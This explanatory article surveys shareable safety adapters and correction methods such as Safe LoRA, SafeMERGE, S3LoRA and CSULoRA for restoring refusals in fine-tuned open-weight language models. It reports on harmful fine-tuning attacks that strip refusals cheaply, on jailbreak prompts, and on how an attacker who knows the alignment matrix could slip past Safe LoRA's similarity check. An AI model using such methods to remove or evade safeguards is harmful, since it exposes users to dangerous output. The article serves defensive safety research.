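# Shareable safety adapters for fine-tuned models, and whether safeguards spread as easily as capabilities

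## Safety adapters and the problem they are meant to solve

A safety adapter is a shareable module or procedure meant to restore or add safe behaviour to an AI model that someone else has fine-tuned. The target is usually an open-weight language model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine what the model computes) so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are families of such models.

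Developers commonly release these models in two versions. The base model has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The developer trains the base model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this produces the aligned model, often labelled "chat" or "instruct". The refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities, not on a separate component, so anyone who alters those weights may alter the refusals too.

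Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to fit a model to a task, a subject or a style. Many people publish their fine-tuned models on a model hub, a site for uploading and downloading models. The company Hugging Face runs the largest open hub, and *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) began its survey with 834,963 models retrieved from it. Uploaders can state which model they started from, what data they used and how they trained the new model.

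### LoRA, and why adapters are cheap to share

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each fine-tuned copy takes up as much space as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed storing only a compressed form of the change. Take one weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, and the adapted matrix is

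W' = W + BA

The number r is the rank, and it caps how many independent directions the change can have. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. (In practice a constant also scales the product BA.)

A full update to a weight matrix has d × k numbers, while LoRA's two thin matrices together have r × (d + k), where r is the rank, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × 8192 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or roughly 0.4%. The saving can be larger over a whole model because people often attach LoRA to only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each fine-tune of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At those sizes, a hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the model, instead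 of 35 terabytes for full copies.

A user can load a LoRA adapter alongside the original weights, or merge it by adding BA to W once and keeping the sum. Subtracting BA recovers the original weights. Adapters can also be added to one another, which makes a safety LoRA conceivable. If one small file can add a skill or a writing style to a model, another might add refusals. The matrices can always be added when their shapes match, but experiments are needed to show whether the behaviours also combine cleanly.

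### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

The demand for safety adapters goes back to a finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. They then calculated the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of replies scoring 5.

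A deliberate attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using ten harmful fine-tuning examples, cost less than $0.20 and raised the model's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples with no toxic content, which trained the model to take on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, had almost the same effect. More surprisingly, ordinary data also made models more harmful. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data only partly offset this increase. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8%.

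Safety adapters matter most when fine-tuning removes a model's refusals by accident. Someone who fine-tuned a model on customer-service transcripts and lost some refusals in the process might well want them restored, while someone who removed them deliberately has no reason to install a file that puts them back.

Later studies mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing:

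ASR = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests asked

Studies differ in what they count as "answered". Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, count any reply that contains none of a list of refusal phrases as a successful attack. Others have a second language model judge each reply. A keyword list will count gibberish as a success, along with a reply that explains the dangers of a request without helping with it. Figures obtained in different ways are therefore not directly comparable, and neither is the harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues, which leaves out replies scoring 4. A model can also reach a low ASR by refusing everything, so a low ASR means little unless the same study reports how well the model still does its task and how often it refuses harmless requests.

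Recent work has found both larger and smaller effects than the 2023 paper did. At the upper end, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned aligned models on just 100 harmless examples. The ASR rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science question set fell by only about 10%. Inside the models, the signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and a fixed refusal-style opening to the reply could halve the ASR without changing the weights. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a small repair, because a file of a few megabytes would have much more to restore if fine-tuning had erased the model's representation of what is harmful.

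*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations for why fine-tuning weakens alignment: that alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, that it occupies a sparse set of parameters, that models revert towards their pre-trained behaviour, or that the fine-tuning data resembles the alignment data too closely.

Even narrow, harmless data can weaken a model's safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on grade-school maths problems did so substantially for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, got more mixed results with four models of one to eight billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. Harmful replies generally increased during the first one or two passes over the data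 and then declined. By the fifth pass, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average than before fine-tuning. The two 8B models were about as safe as before, and Qwen-3-4B, which had started out rather unsafe, had improved. By contrast, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that ASR keeps rising as training continues, though less steeply for maths and code than for harmful data. Nobody seems to have reconciled the two results.

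Some of the disagreement may come from how safety is measured. Several models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge model marked many of those letters as unsafe. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, that a choice as minor as the sampling temperature, which sets how random the replies are, could shift measured safety considerably.

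All these experiments used models fine-tuned in the laboratory. Models that strangers have uploaded are a better guide for a shareable repair, but the evidence on them is more limited. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of two small models from Hugging Face. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower than it did on a 100-point safety scale. That average includes the base model, which never had safety training, and a version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. Without those two, the mean drop is about 3.3 points, most of it due to a single model. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop. One of them gained 18 points on safety but lost nearly 30 on the test for needless refusals, so it had probably become more likely to refuse in general. Results for medical models are also mixed. *Benchmarking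 the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) paired fourteen of them with general-purpose counterparts and found that the medical model had fewer violations in seven pairs, no better than chance.

Fine-tuning does erode safeguards, sometimes severely, but the amount varies widely between models. Han and Takahashi found that neither the stated task nor the safety notes on a model's page could replace a test, so a downloader cannot tell from the page which fine-tuned models have weaker safeguards.

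### Four kinds of shareable safeguard

Proposals for repairing or guarding a fine-tuned model differ in what their makers hand out and in what the recipient then has to do.

**Correction procedures** are shared as code. Whoever holds the finished fine-tune runs the code on it and gets corrected weights back. Safe LoRA, the best-known example, requires no data or training, only the fine-tune and the weights of the base and aligned models. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present another, SPECTRA, in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It computes a "refusal direction" in the aligned model, the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts, and writes it into the fine-tune's weights. They tested it on publicly available medical, legal and financial models. The same procedure can be used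 on different fine-tunes, but it has to be run separately on each one.

**Added weight modules** are files of weights that the maker computes once and publishes for other people to attach to their models. The simplest kind is a safety LoRA. SafeGene (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) is a module that can be reused across fine-tunes with a compatible architecture, after a short recalibration on each. Han and Takahashi's adapter needs no recalibration. Each base family has one file, which the user loads as is. Loading a file is less work for the recipient than running a correction procedure, and standard software for loading LoRA files can do it.

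A developer could also distribute a **repair generator**, a second neural network that takes in information about a particular fine-tune and produces a repair for it. The recipient would run this network once per model. Researchers have worked on generating ordinary LoRA weights, as in *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025), but that is not a safety method, and generating safety repairs is still mostly hypothetical.

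A **filter** is a separate model that checks the generating model's inputs or outputs without changing its weights. Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are examples, and both output a verdict and a risk category. Because a filter works on text, it can be used with a generating model of any architecture. However, the deployer has to keep a second model running, and someone who downloads only the generating model gets none of the filter's protection.

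The boundaries are not strict in practice. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library, combines safer fine-tuning methods, repairs for finished models and deployment filters. The safer fine-tuning methods differ from a safety adapter because the fine-tuner has to choose them at the start, so they don't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

### Whether a module works, and whether anyone installs it

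To protect anybody, a published safety adapter must first work on models it was not made for. Its maker will have tried it on a handful of fine-tunes, and the next user will have a different one, perhaps merged from several others. A correction for a 4096 by 4096 matrix cannot be added to a matrix of another size, and even where the sizes match, a direction that represents refusal in one family of models may not represent anything in another. Within a family, the safety change and the task change act on the same weights, so either may undermine the other. Experiments can settle whether an adapter works on a new model if they measure harmful replies, task performance and needless refusals before and after adding it, preferably on models the experimenters did not train.

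The other question is whether people will use safety adapters. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who turns an aligned model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never checks whether it survived. That developer would have no reason to look for a repair, however good it was. The relevant evidence is how often people download these adapters, build on them or include them in applications, which benchmark scores don't measure.

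Whether safety adapters spread also depends on who is expected to use them. Han and Takahashi imagine an organisation that identifies a model's family, loads the matching adapter from a library, and then decides whether to release the model. Such an organisation has a reputation to protect and perhaps a compliance team. A hobbyist choosing between adapters on a hub has neither, and may think an adapter that only makes the model refuse more requests makes it worse.

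## Projection methods: Safe LoRA and its successors

Correcting a finished fine-tune requires separating the part of the weight change that weakened refusals from the part that taught the task. Projection methods do this using weights that the model's developer has already published. They subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to find the change that alignment training made, then compare the fine-tuning change with it. Hsu and colleagues introduced the approach with Safe LoRA. Most later methods modify Safe LoRA or use it as a baseline.

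### How Safe LoRA works

Safe LoRA handles each weight matrix that the fine-tune changed separately. (The papers call each of these matrices a "layer".) It has four steps.

1. Form the alignment matrix V, which is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's weights.

2. Build a square matrix from V that will act on the fine-tune's update. Hsu and colleagues give two versions. The exact one is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the textbook formula for projecting onto the space that the columns of V span. The fast one is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

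3. Multiply the update ΔW = BA by this matrix and compare the result with the original update by cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular:

   similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ ÷ (‖ΔW‖ × ‖CΔW‖)

   The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products.

4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone. The user can also skip the threshold and replace a fixed number of layers, starting with the lowest similarities.

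Since C(BA) = (CB)A, the correction changes only the thin matrix B, so the adapter stays the same size and its owner can publish it like any other LoRA file. The fast version took 0.0086 seconds per layer on an H100 GPU, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact version, and was used for the paper's main results on harmful data.

The method depends on Hsu and colleagues' hypothesis that V gives the direction of alignment, and that an update with low similarity reduces safety because it departs from that direction. As they acknowledge, V also contains everything else that turned a text predictor into a chatbot, such as following instructions and keeping to a conversational format. They found that they could replace the base model with an aligned model they had fine-tuned on harmful examples, and the repaired model's harmfulness scores were almost the same.

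### A worked example, and a difficulty with the mathematics

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two directions instead of several thousand. Let V = diag(0.3, 0.1), a matrix with 0.3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that alignment training changed the first direction three times as strongly as the second. Let the fine-tune's update be the column (1, 1), which has length 1.41. The fast version then gives:

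- VVᵀ = diag(0.09, 0.01), and ‖V‖ = √0.10 ≈ 0.316
- C ≈ diag(0.285, 0.032)
- C applied to (1, 1) ≈ (0.285, 0.032), which has length 0.29
- similarity ≈ 0.316 ÷ (1.41 × 0.286) ≈ 0.78

The procedure would replace this update at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.5. The replacement is about 80% shorter than the update, with the first entry reduced to 28% of its original size and the second to 3%.

C reweights the directions of an update, favouring those that alignment training changed most, and rescales the whole update. This is not a projection in the mathematical sense. A projection keeps everything inside a chosen space and removes everything outside it, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Applying C a second time would shrink the example again, to about (0.081, 0.001).

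The rescaling depends on the size of V. Multiplying V by ten, to diag(3, 1), would leave the similarity at 0.78 but give the replacement a length of 2.86, longer than the original update. Real alignment matrices have small entries, so updates shrink. For a square V, the average factor by which C multiplies a direction equals the root-mean-square entry of V. If alignment training moved a typical weight by 0.001, a direction would keep a thousandth of its length on average. The strongest directions would keep more, but replacement would nearly delete most updates.

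The similarity score also doesn't quite measure what the hypothesis requires. Suppose the update is (0, 1), entirely in the direction that alignment training barely touched. C turns it into (0, 0.032), which is much shorter but points the same way, so its similarity is 1 and the procedure leaves it untouched. A low score means that an update is spread over directions that V weights very unequally, which isn't the same as pointing away from alignment. An attacker who knows V might therefore evade the check by keeping the update within a single direction of C. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt to a publicly known method.

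The exact version has a more basic problem. If V is square and invertible, then

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged. In geometric terms, the columns of V already span the whole space, so no part of an update can lie outside it. Every similarity would be 1 and the procedure would never alter anything. The query and value matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, 4096 by 4096, and the difference between two full sets of trained weights is almost certain to be invertible.

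The reported results don't fit this. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the unrepaired model had a harmfulness score of 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The exact version lowered the score to 1.18, but an identity matrix would have left it unchanged. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The cause may be numerical, because inverting a nearly singular matrix at limited precision can give a result far from the true inverse. Alternatively, the code may add a small constant before inverting, or drop weak directions.

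A third possibility comes from the paper's rationale, which describes V as a vector in the space of all weight matrices. If V is unrolled into one column of 16.8 million numbers, VᵀV is a single number and the formula does give a projection, onto a line. That projection would keep only the component of the update proportional to V, which would be very small for most updates. However, it would need no matrix inversion, and the paper attributes the exact version's slowness to inverting a matrix.

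All three explanations are guesses. No later paper seems to mention the difficulty, and *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) builds its own method on the exact formula. Anyone planning to use the exact version should first check whether it changes the original update at all. The fast version does change the weights, but experiments are needed to show whether the change helps.

### What the repair removes

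Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They measured attack success rate (ASR) by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases. The task score in the table is either MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, or Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

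| Fine-tuning data and model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after Safe LoRA | Task score (before, after fine-tuning, after Safe LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.03% | 95.76% | 3.03% | MT-Bench 6.31, 4.54, 6.34 |
| 100 harmful examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.27% | 94.85% | 6.36% | MT-Bench 5.18, 5.85, 5.05 |
| Summaries plus 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% | Rouge-1 34%, 50.66%, 49.79% |
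| Summaries plus 100 harmful examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% | Rouge-1 28.66%, 49.37%, 49.04% |
| Summaries plus 100 harmful examples, Gemma | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% | Rouge-1 32.38%, 49.95%, 46.49% |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.03% | 86.67% | 6.67% | MT-Bench 6.31, 5.06, 5.62 |

In the first row, the harmful examples had removed nearly all of Llama-2's refusals, and Safe LoRA restored them to exactly the original level. The MT-Bench score also returned to its original value, which suggests that Safe LoRA may have mostly deleted the update and left the original aligned model.

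Other results in the paper support this inference. In this test Hsu and colleagues replaced the updates in every layer, rather than only in selected layers. Harmful fine-tuning had lowered Llama-2's MT-Bench score and raised Llama-3's, and in both cases the repair brought the score back close to the original. When they fine-tuned all of Llama-2's weights instead of using LoRA, the repaired model again had an ASR of 3.03%, with an MT-Bench score of 6.40. They justify replacing every layer by showing that harmful updates are further from their projected versions than harmless ones are. That distance also grows with the size of the update, so it's weak evidence that harmful updates point in an unsafe direction. It would help to know how much of each update's length remained after the repair.

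When a model has been fine-tuned only on harmful examples, deletion loses nothing useful, but not loading the adapter would work just as well. The summarisation test is more informative because the fine-tuning also taught the model a useful skill. Hsu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with the 100 harmful examples. With the threshold set at 0.35, the procedure replaced seven layers, about 11% of those that LoRA had changed. ASR fell from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the Rouge-1 score for summarisation fell by less than a point and stayed far above the original model's 34%.

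This rules out deletion of the whole update, but the procedure may still have deleted the update in those seven layers while the other layers preserved the skill. If so, Safe LoRA would be useful for its choice of layers, and its replacement formula would hardly matter. The best available check is SPLoRA, a pruning method by Ao and colleagues, which also compares each update with its projection but then sets the worst layers' updates to zero. They repeated the mixed summarisation test on four models, and deletion did slightly better than Safe LoRA on all of them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ASR was 25.32% without repair, 8.57% with Safe LoRA and 6.92% with SPLoRA. On Gemma the figures were 70.46%, 33.56% and 25.64%. Rouge scores were also higher with deletion on every model. Because SPLoRA chooses its layers by a different score, this isn't a clean test of the replacement alone, but it gives no sign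 that preserving part of the update, as Safe LoRA does, is better than deleting it.

The experiment with no harmful data is the most relevant to accidental damage. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on summaries alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 3.03% to 9.70%, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 3.94% with no loss on the task. Llama-3 had little damage to repair. Its ASR was 7.27% after harmless fine-tuning, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 6.97% while reducing the Rouge-1 score from 49.04% to 47.64%.

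The Alpaca result is harder to interpret. The model's ASR was 86.67%, but its average harmfulness score was only 2.25 out of 5, so many of the replies that the keyword list counted as successful attacks can't have been very harmful. The list can also miss harmful replies, because it treats "illegal" and "Hello!" as signs of refusal. The harmfulness score fell to 1.09 after the repair, so the improvement was real, though smaller than the ASR figures imply. Hsu and colleagues left Llama-3 out of this test because fine-tuning it on Alpaca at a sensible learning rate raised its ASR by only about three points.

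Someone repairing an unfamiliar model would have trouble deciding how many layers to replace. Hsu and colleagues replaced about 11% of layers for Llama-2 and 35% for Llama-3, and attributed the difference to Llama-3's weaker alignment. When they increased the share of harmful data in Llama-2's training mix from 10% to 30% and then 50%, they increased the number of replaced layers from 7 to 18 and then 34. ASR after repair stayed between about 9% and 12%, but they knew how much harmful data each model was trained on, and a downloader usually does not. ASR before repair also varied, from 18.18% in this series to 45.45% in the main test with about 10% harmful data in both, so differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

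### SafeMERGE: blending in a safety LoRA

If the part of the update that Safe LoRA preserves contributes little, something more useful could take its place. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep the fast formula and the similarity test but use them only to decide which layers need repair. In each of those layers they blend the fine-tune's update with the matching update from a safety LoRA:

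merged update = α × fine-tune's update + (1 − α) × safety LoRA's update

SafeMERGE uses a weight α between 0 and 1, set to 0.7 for one Qwen-2 model. It creates the safety LoRA by fine-tuning the aligned model on between 100 and 2,500 public examples of harmful prompts with safe replies, and keeps the version that proves least harmful. Because this LoRA isn't specific to any task, one file can serve every fine-tune of the same model. SafeMERGE is therefore partly a correction procedure and partly an added weight module.

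Four models were fine-tuned on grade-school maths and, separately, on biomedical questions. Safety was measured as the share of replies to harmful prompts that a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified as unsafe. The table gives the results for three of the models after fine-tuning on maths, using a set of harmful prompts called DirectHarm.

| Model | Unsafe replies before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After Safe LoRA | After SafeMERGE | Maths accuracy (fine-tuned, Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE) |
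|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 27.37%, 26.15%, 26.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 78.24%, 77.90%, 78.50% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 70.13%, 74.37%, 72.90% |

On Llama-2, Safe LoRA achieved most of the safety improvement that SafeMERGE did. It removed less than half of the damage on Qwen-2 and only about a third on Qwen-2.5, while SafeMERGE left Qwen-2 giving fewer than half as many unsafe replies as it did before any fine-tuning. Removing part of an update is unlikely to explain how a model became safer than the original, so the improvement presumably comes mostly from the refusals that the safety LoRA adds. The safety LoRA may also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Djuhera and colleagues check that the model still follows instructions and answers general-knowledge questions,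 but neither check measures needless refusals.

SafeMERGE worked best with thresholds between about 0.6 and 0.8, well above the 0.35 used in the original summarisation test. At those settings it altered 28 to 34 layers per model. Choosing layers by the straight-line distance between an update and its projection cut Llama-3.1's maths accuracy from 78.24% to 42.10% and reduced unsafe replies only to 17.4%.

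That result is hard to reconcile with SPLoRA. Its score for each layer, E-DIEM, subtracts the average distance from the layer's straight-line distance and multiplies the result by a factor that is the same for every layer. Ranking layers by E-DIEM therefore gives the same order as ranking them by distance, yet Ao and colleagues report good task scores after deleting the top-ranked layers. The two papers used different tasks and different replacements, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

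### S3LoRA: judging the adapter file alone

All these methods need both the base and the aligned model. Ao and Rumchurn (2025) object in *S3LoRA* that many developers release only one of the two. Even when both are available, the fine-tune may be several steps removed from them. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that accepts images, comes from LLaVA, which comes from Llama, and the difference between two Llama models captures nothing of the training that produced LLaVA.

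S3LoRA therefore looks only at the adapter file. It breaks each layer's update into separate directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength, and calculates a sharpness score:

sharpness = largest singular value ÷ sum of the singular values

A rank-8 update spread evenly over its eight directions would have a sharpness score of 0.125, and one concentrated in a single direction would score 1. S3LoRA sets the updates of the ten highest-scoring layers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the main test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this removed the update from every layer that scored above about 0.42.

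Ao and Rumchurn assume that concentrated changes are more likely to be unstable or unsafe, but acknowledge that this may not hold in every domain. Training on one narrow skill could also produce a concentrated update, and without a reference model, the procedure can't distinguish a harmful concentrated change from a useful one. Before calculating the score, they also rescale the singular values to account for the size of each update. But they multiply all the values in a layer by the same number, which cancels when the largest is divided by the sum. The size of the update therefore has no effect on the score, except through a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

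The experiments provide only limited support. The main application is agent planning, in which a model draws up a sequence of actions. On the first planning dataset, fine-tuning lowered the aligned model's ASR from 3.65% to 2.36%, and S3LoRA lowered it further to 1.23%. On the second, fine-tuning lowered ASR from 22.14% to 21.15%, and S3LoRA lowered it to 16.34%. In both cases fine-tuning had already made the model safer by this measure, so there was no loss of safety for S3LoRA to reverse.

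Alpaca on Llama-2 is a better test because ASR was 25.31% after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA reduced it to 7.54%, SPLoRA to 5.64% and S3LoRA to 4.75%, with almost no effect on task scores. The paper also reports a summarisation test on Gemma, but most of its task scores match those Ao and colleagues reported earlier for Llama-3-8B, and S3LoRA's row contains the task scores they gave for SPLoRA. The Gemma results are best set aside until someone explains the overlap.

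If deleting ten layers is enough, almost anyone could do it without downloading anything beyond the adapter. The evidence so far comes mainly from one test on a 2023 model.

### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of cutting

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) returns to the alignment matrix V but uses it differently. The method finds the strongest directions on the matrix's output and input sides, keeping just enough on each side to account for 95% of V's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). These two sets of directions divide the fine-tune's update into four blocks: one inside both sets, two inside only one set each, and one outside both.

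CSULoRA leaves the block inside both sets unchanged and shrinks each of the others according to how much of the update it holds:

remaining fraction of a block = 1 ÷ (1 + E_block/E_ref)

E_block is the block's energy, and E_ref is the energy of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the energy of the whole update. Suppose the fully aligned block holds 20% of the energy, the two mixed blocks 20% each and the outside block 40%. Then E_ref is 0.25, the mixed blocks keep about 56% of their length, and the outside block keeps about 38%. An update lying entirely outside would keep about 5% of its length. The user doesn't have to choose a threshold. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank, so it is again an ordinary LoRA file.

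Dropping the weakest directions of V should also avoid the difficulty with Safe LoRA's exact projector, because the remaining directions no longer span the whole space. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do not make this argument. Avoiding the difficulty depends on V having enough weak directions to drop. In the two-direction example, the stronger direction holds only 90% of the energy, so the 95% rule would keep both directions and nothing would shrink.

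The tests used 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones. Task performance is the average score on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether replies obey explicit constraints such as a word limit.

| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: ASR | IFEval | Gemma-3-4B-it: ASR | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
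| After Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| After SPLoRA | 52.31% | 81.21% | 50.19% | 86.77% |
| After CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

Safe LoRA worked very well on Gemma and not at all on Llama, with the same data and the same threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues set the threshold to 0.5, the default in the released Safe LoRA code. They also tried 0.35, the value from the original summarisation test, but it replaced so few layers that the adapter behaved almost as it had before the repair. A threshold that suits one model may therefore do nothing on another, and only a safety test would reveal the failure. SPLoRA hardly helped either model at its default of ten layers, which also counts against S3LoRA's practice of always deleting ten.

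CSULoRA restored refusals on both models. On Llama it lost 3.76 points of IFEval performance and kept about 60% of the fine-tune's gain, so the harmful and useful parts of the update were at least partly separable. It is less clear whether V separated them, because much of what CSULoRA does is shrink the update, and the comparison doesn't include the simplest way to do that, multiplying the whole adapter by a number below 1.

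The results come from two small models and one random seed. The ASR figures come from a refusal detector that matches phrases and does not check whether the replies were harmful. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also caution that V may be noisy or mixed with changes unrelated to safety, and they cite research questioning whether safety occupies a separable part of a model's weights.

### Who could run a correction

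Almost anyone can run the computation. Safe LoRA can keep its matrices on disk and load them one layer at a time, and Djuhera and colleagues run the merging step of SafeMERGE on an ordinary processor. People differ in their access to the right weights and their ability to check the result.

The uploader is in the best position to correct a fine-tuned model, because whoever trained it knows which model it started from, what the data contained and how to test the task, and can try several thresholds before publishing the corrected file. The uploader can also prevent the damage instead of repairing it. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GuardSpace, which runs harmful prompts through the aligned model before training, freezes the parts of the weights that matter most for its responses to them, and restricts the adapter to changes that should leave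 those responses alone. The paper reports an average harmful score of 3.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on grade-school maths, against 14.4% for the best earlier method. Like other safer fine-tuning methods, GuardSpace cannot repair a model that has already been fine-tuned.

A host such as Hugging Face could compute the alignment matrices once for each model family and apply them to every uploaded model whose starting model is listed. However, it would seldom have the uploader's task data to check how much the correction had reduced performance on that task.

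Downloaders can also run a correction if they can get the right files. Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA require the adapter and both versions of the original model. For a model with seven billion parameters, each version is a download of about 14 gigabytes. SafeMERGE also requires a safety LoRA for that model. If the uploader has published only merged weights, the downloader can recover the update by subtracting the aligned model, but only if they know exactly which model was used and nobody has since quantised the weights (rounded them to save space). S3LoRA requires only the adapter, as a separate file.

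The downloader then has to test whether the correction worked. In the CSULoRA tests, the Llama model answered 62% of harmful requests after correction with Safe LoRA at the default threshold. Someone who made the same correction without running a safety test would have had good reason to think the model was repaired.

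## Safety modules that attach to a fine-tuned model

Projection methods alter the weight change made by fine-tuning, whereas a safety module leaves it intact and adds a second change, trained in advance to produce refusals. The recipient doesn't have to obtain the base and aligned models or work out which layers to correct. But both changes act on the same weights, so the approach works only if the refusals and the task skill don't interfere with each other.

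### Safety as a separate low-rank change

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, argue that safety is separable in this way. They took chat models that still answered many jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals) and trained them further on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies. In some runs they trained all the weights, and in others only a LoRA adapter.

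Changing every weight nearly eliminated harmful replies but damaged the models. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 18.30% to 0.05%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.48 to 9.34. Mou and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models trained this way often refused harmless questions. Training Llama with LoRA on the same data lowered its ASR to 0.45% and its MMLU score only to 53.49. With LoRA, the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 40.05% to 7.80%, also with small losses. Mistral-7B lost more, about 6% of its MMLU score.

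Their explanation is geometric. A weight matrix can be broken into input directions, each with a strength. Let V₀ hold the strongest input directions of the original matrix, and V_Δ those of the safety change ΔW. If the two sets are nearly perpendicular, then

V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

An input along V₀ has almost no component along V_Δ, so multiplying it by ΔW gives almost zero and the model processes it much as before. Mou and colleagues took the eight strongest directions from each of V₀ and V_Δ, calculated the cosine for all 64 pairs and kept the largest. This was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, even in the matrices with the most overlap, and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

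Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of the roughly 14,000 cosines in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B would be around 0.06 by chance. The LoRA result is therefore close to what an update unrelated to the model's main directions would show. Full fine-tuning's move towards those directions is more striking. LoRA adapters trained on finance and code overlapped with the main directions more than the safety adapter did, which is some evidence that refusals are less entangled with a model's existing abilities than finance and coding skills are.

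However, eight directions are a small fraction of those in a large matrix. The input directions of a square, invertible matrix cover the whole space, so no update can be perpendicular to all of them. The cosines also compare the safety change with the original weights, but someone who adds a safety LoRA to a fine-tune needs to know whether it overlaps with the fine-tune's own update.

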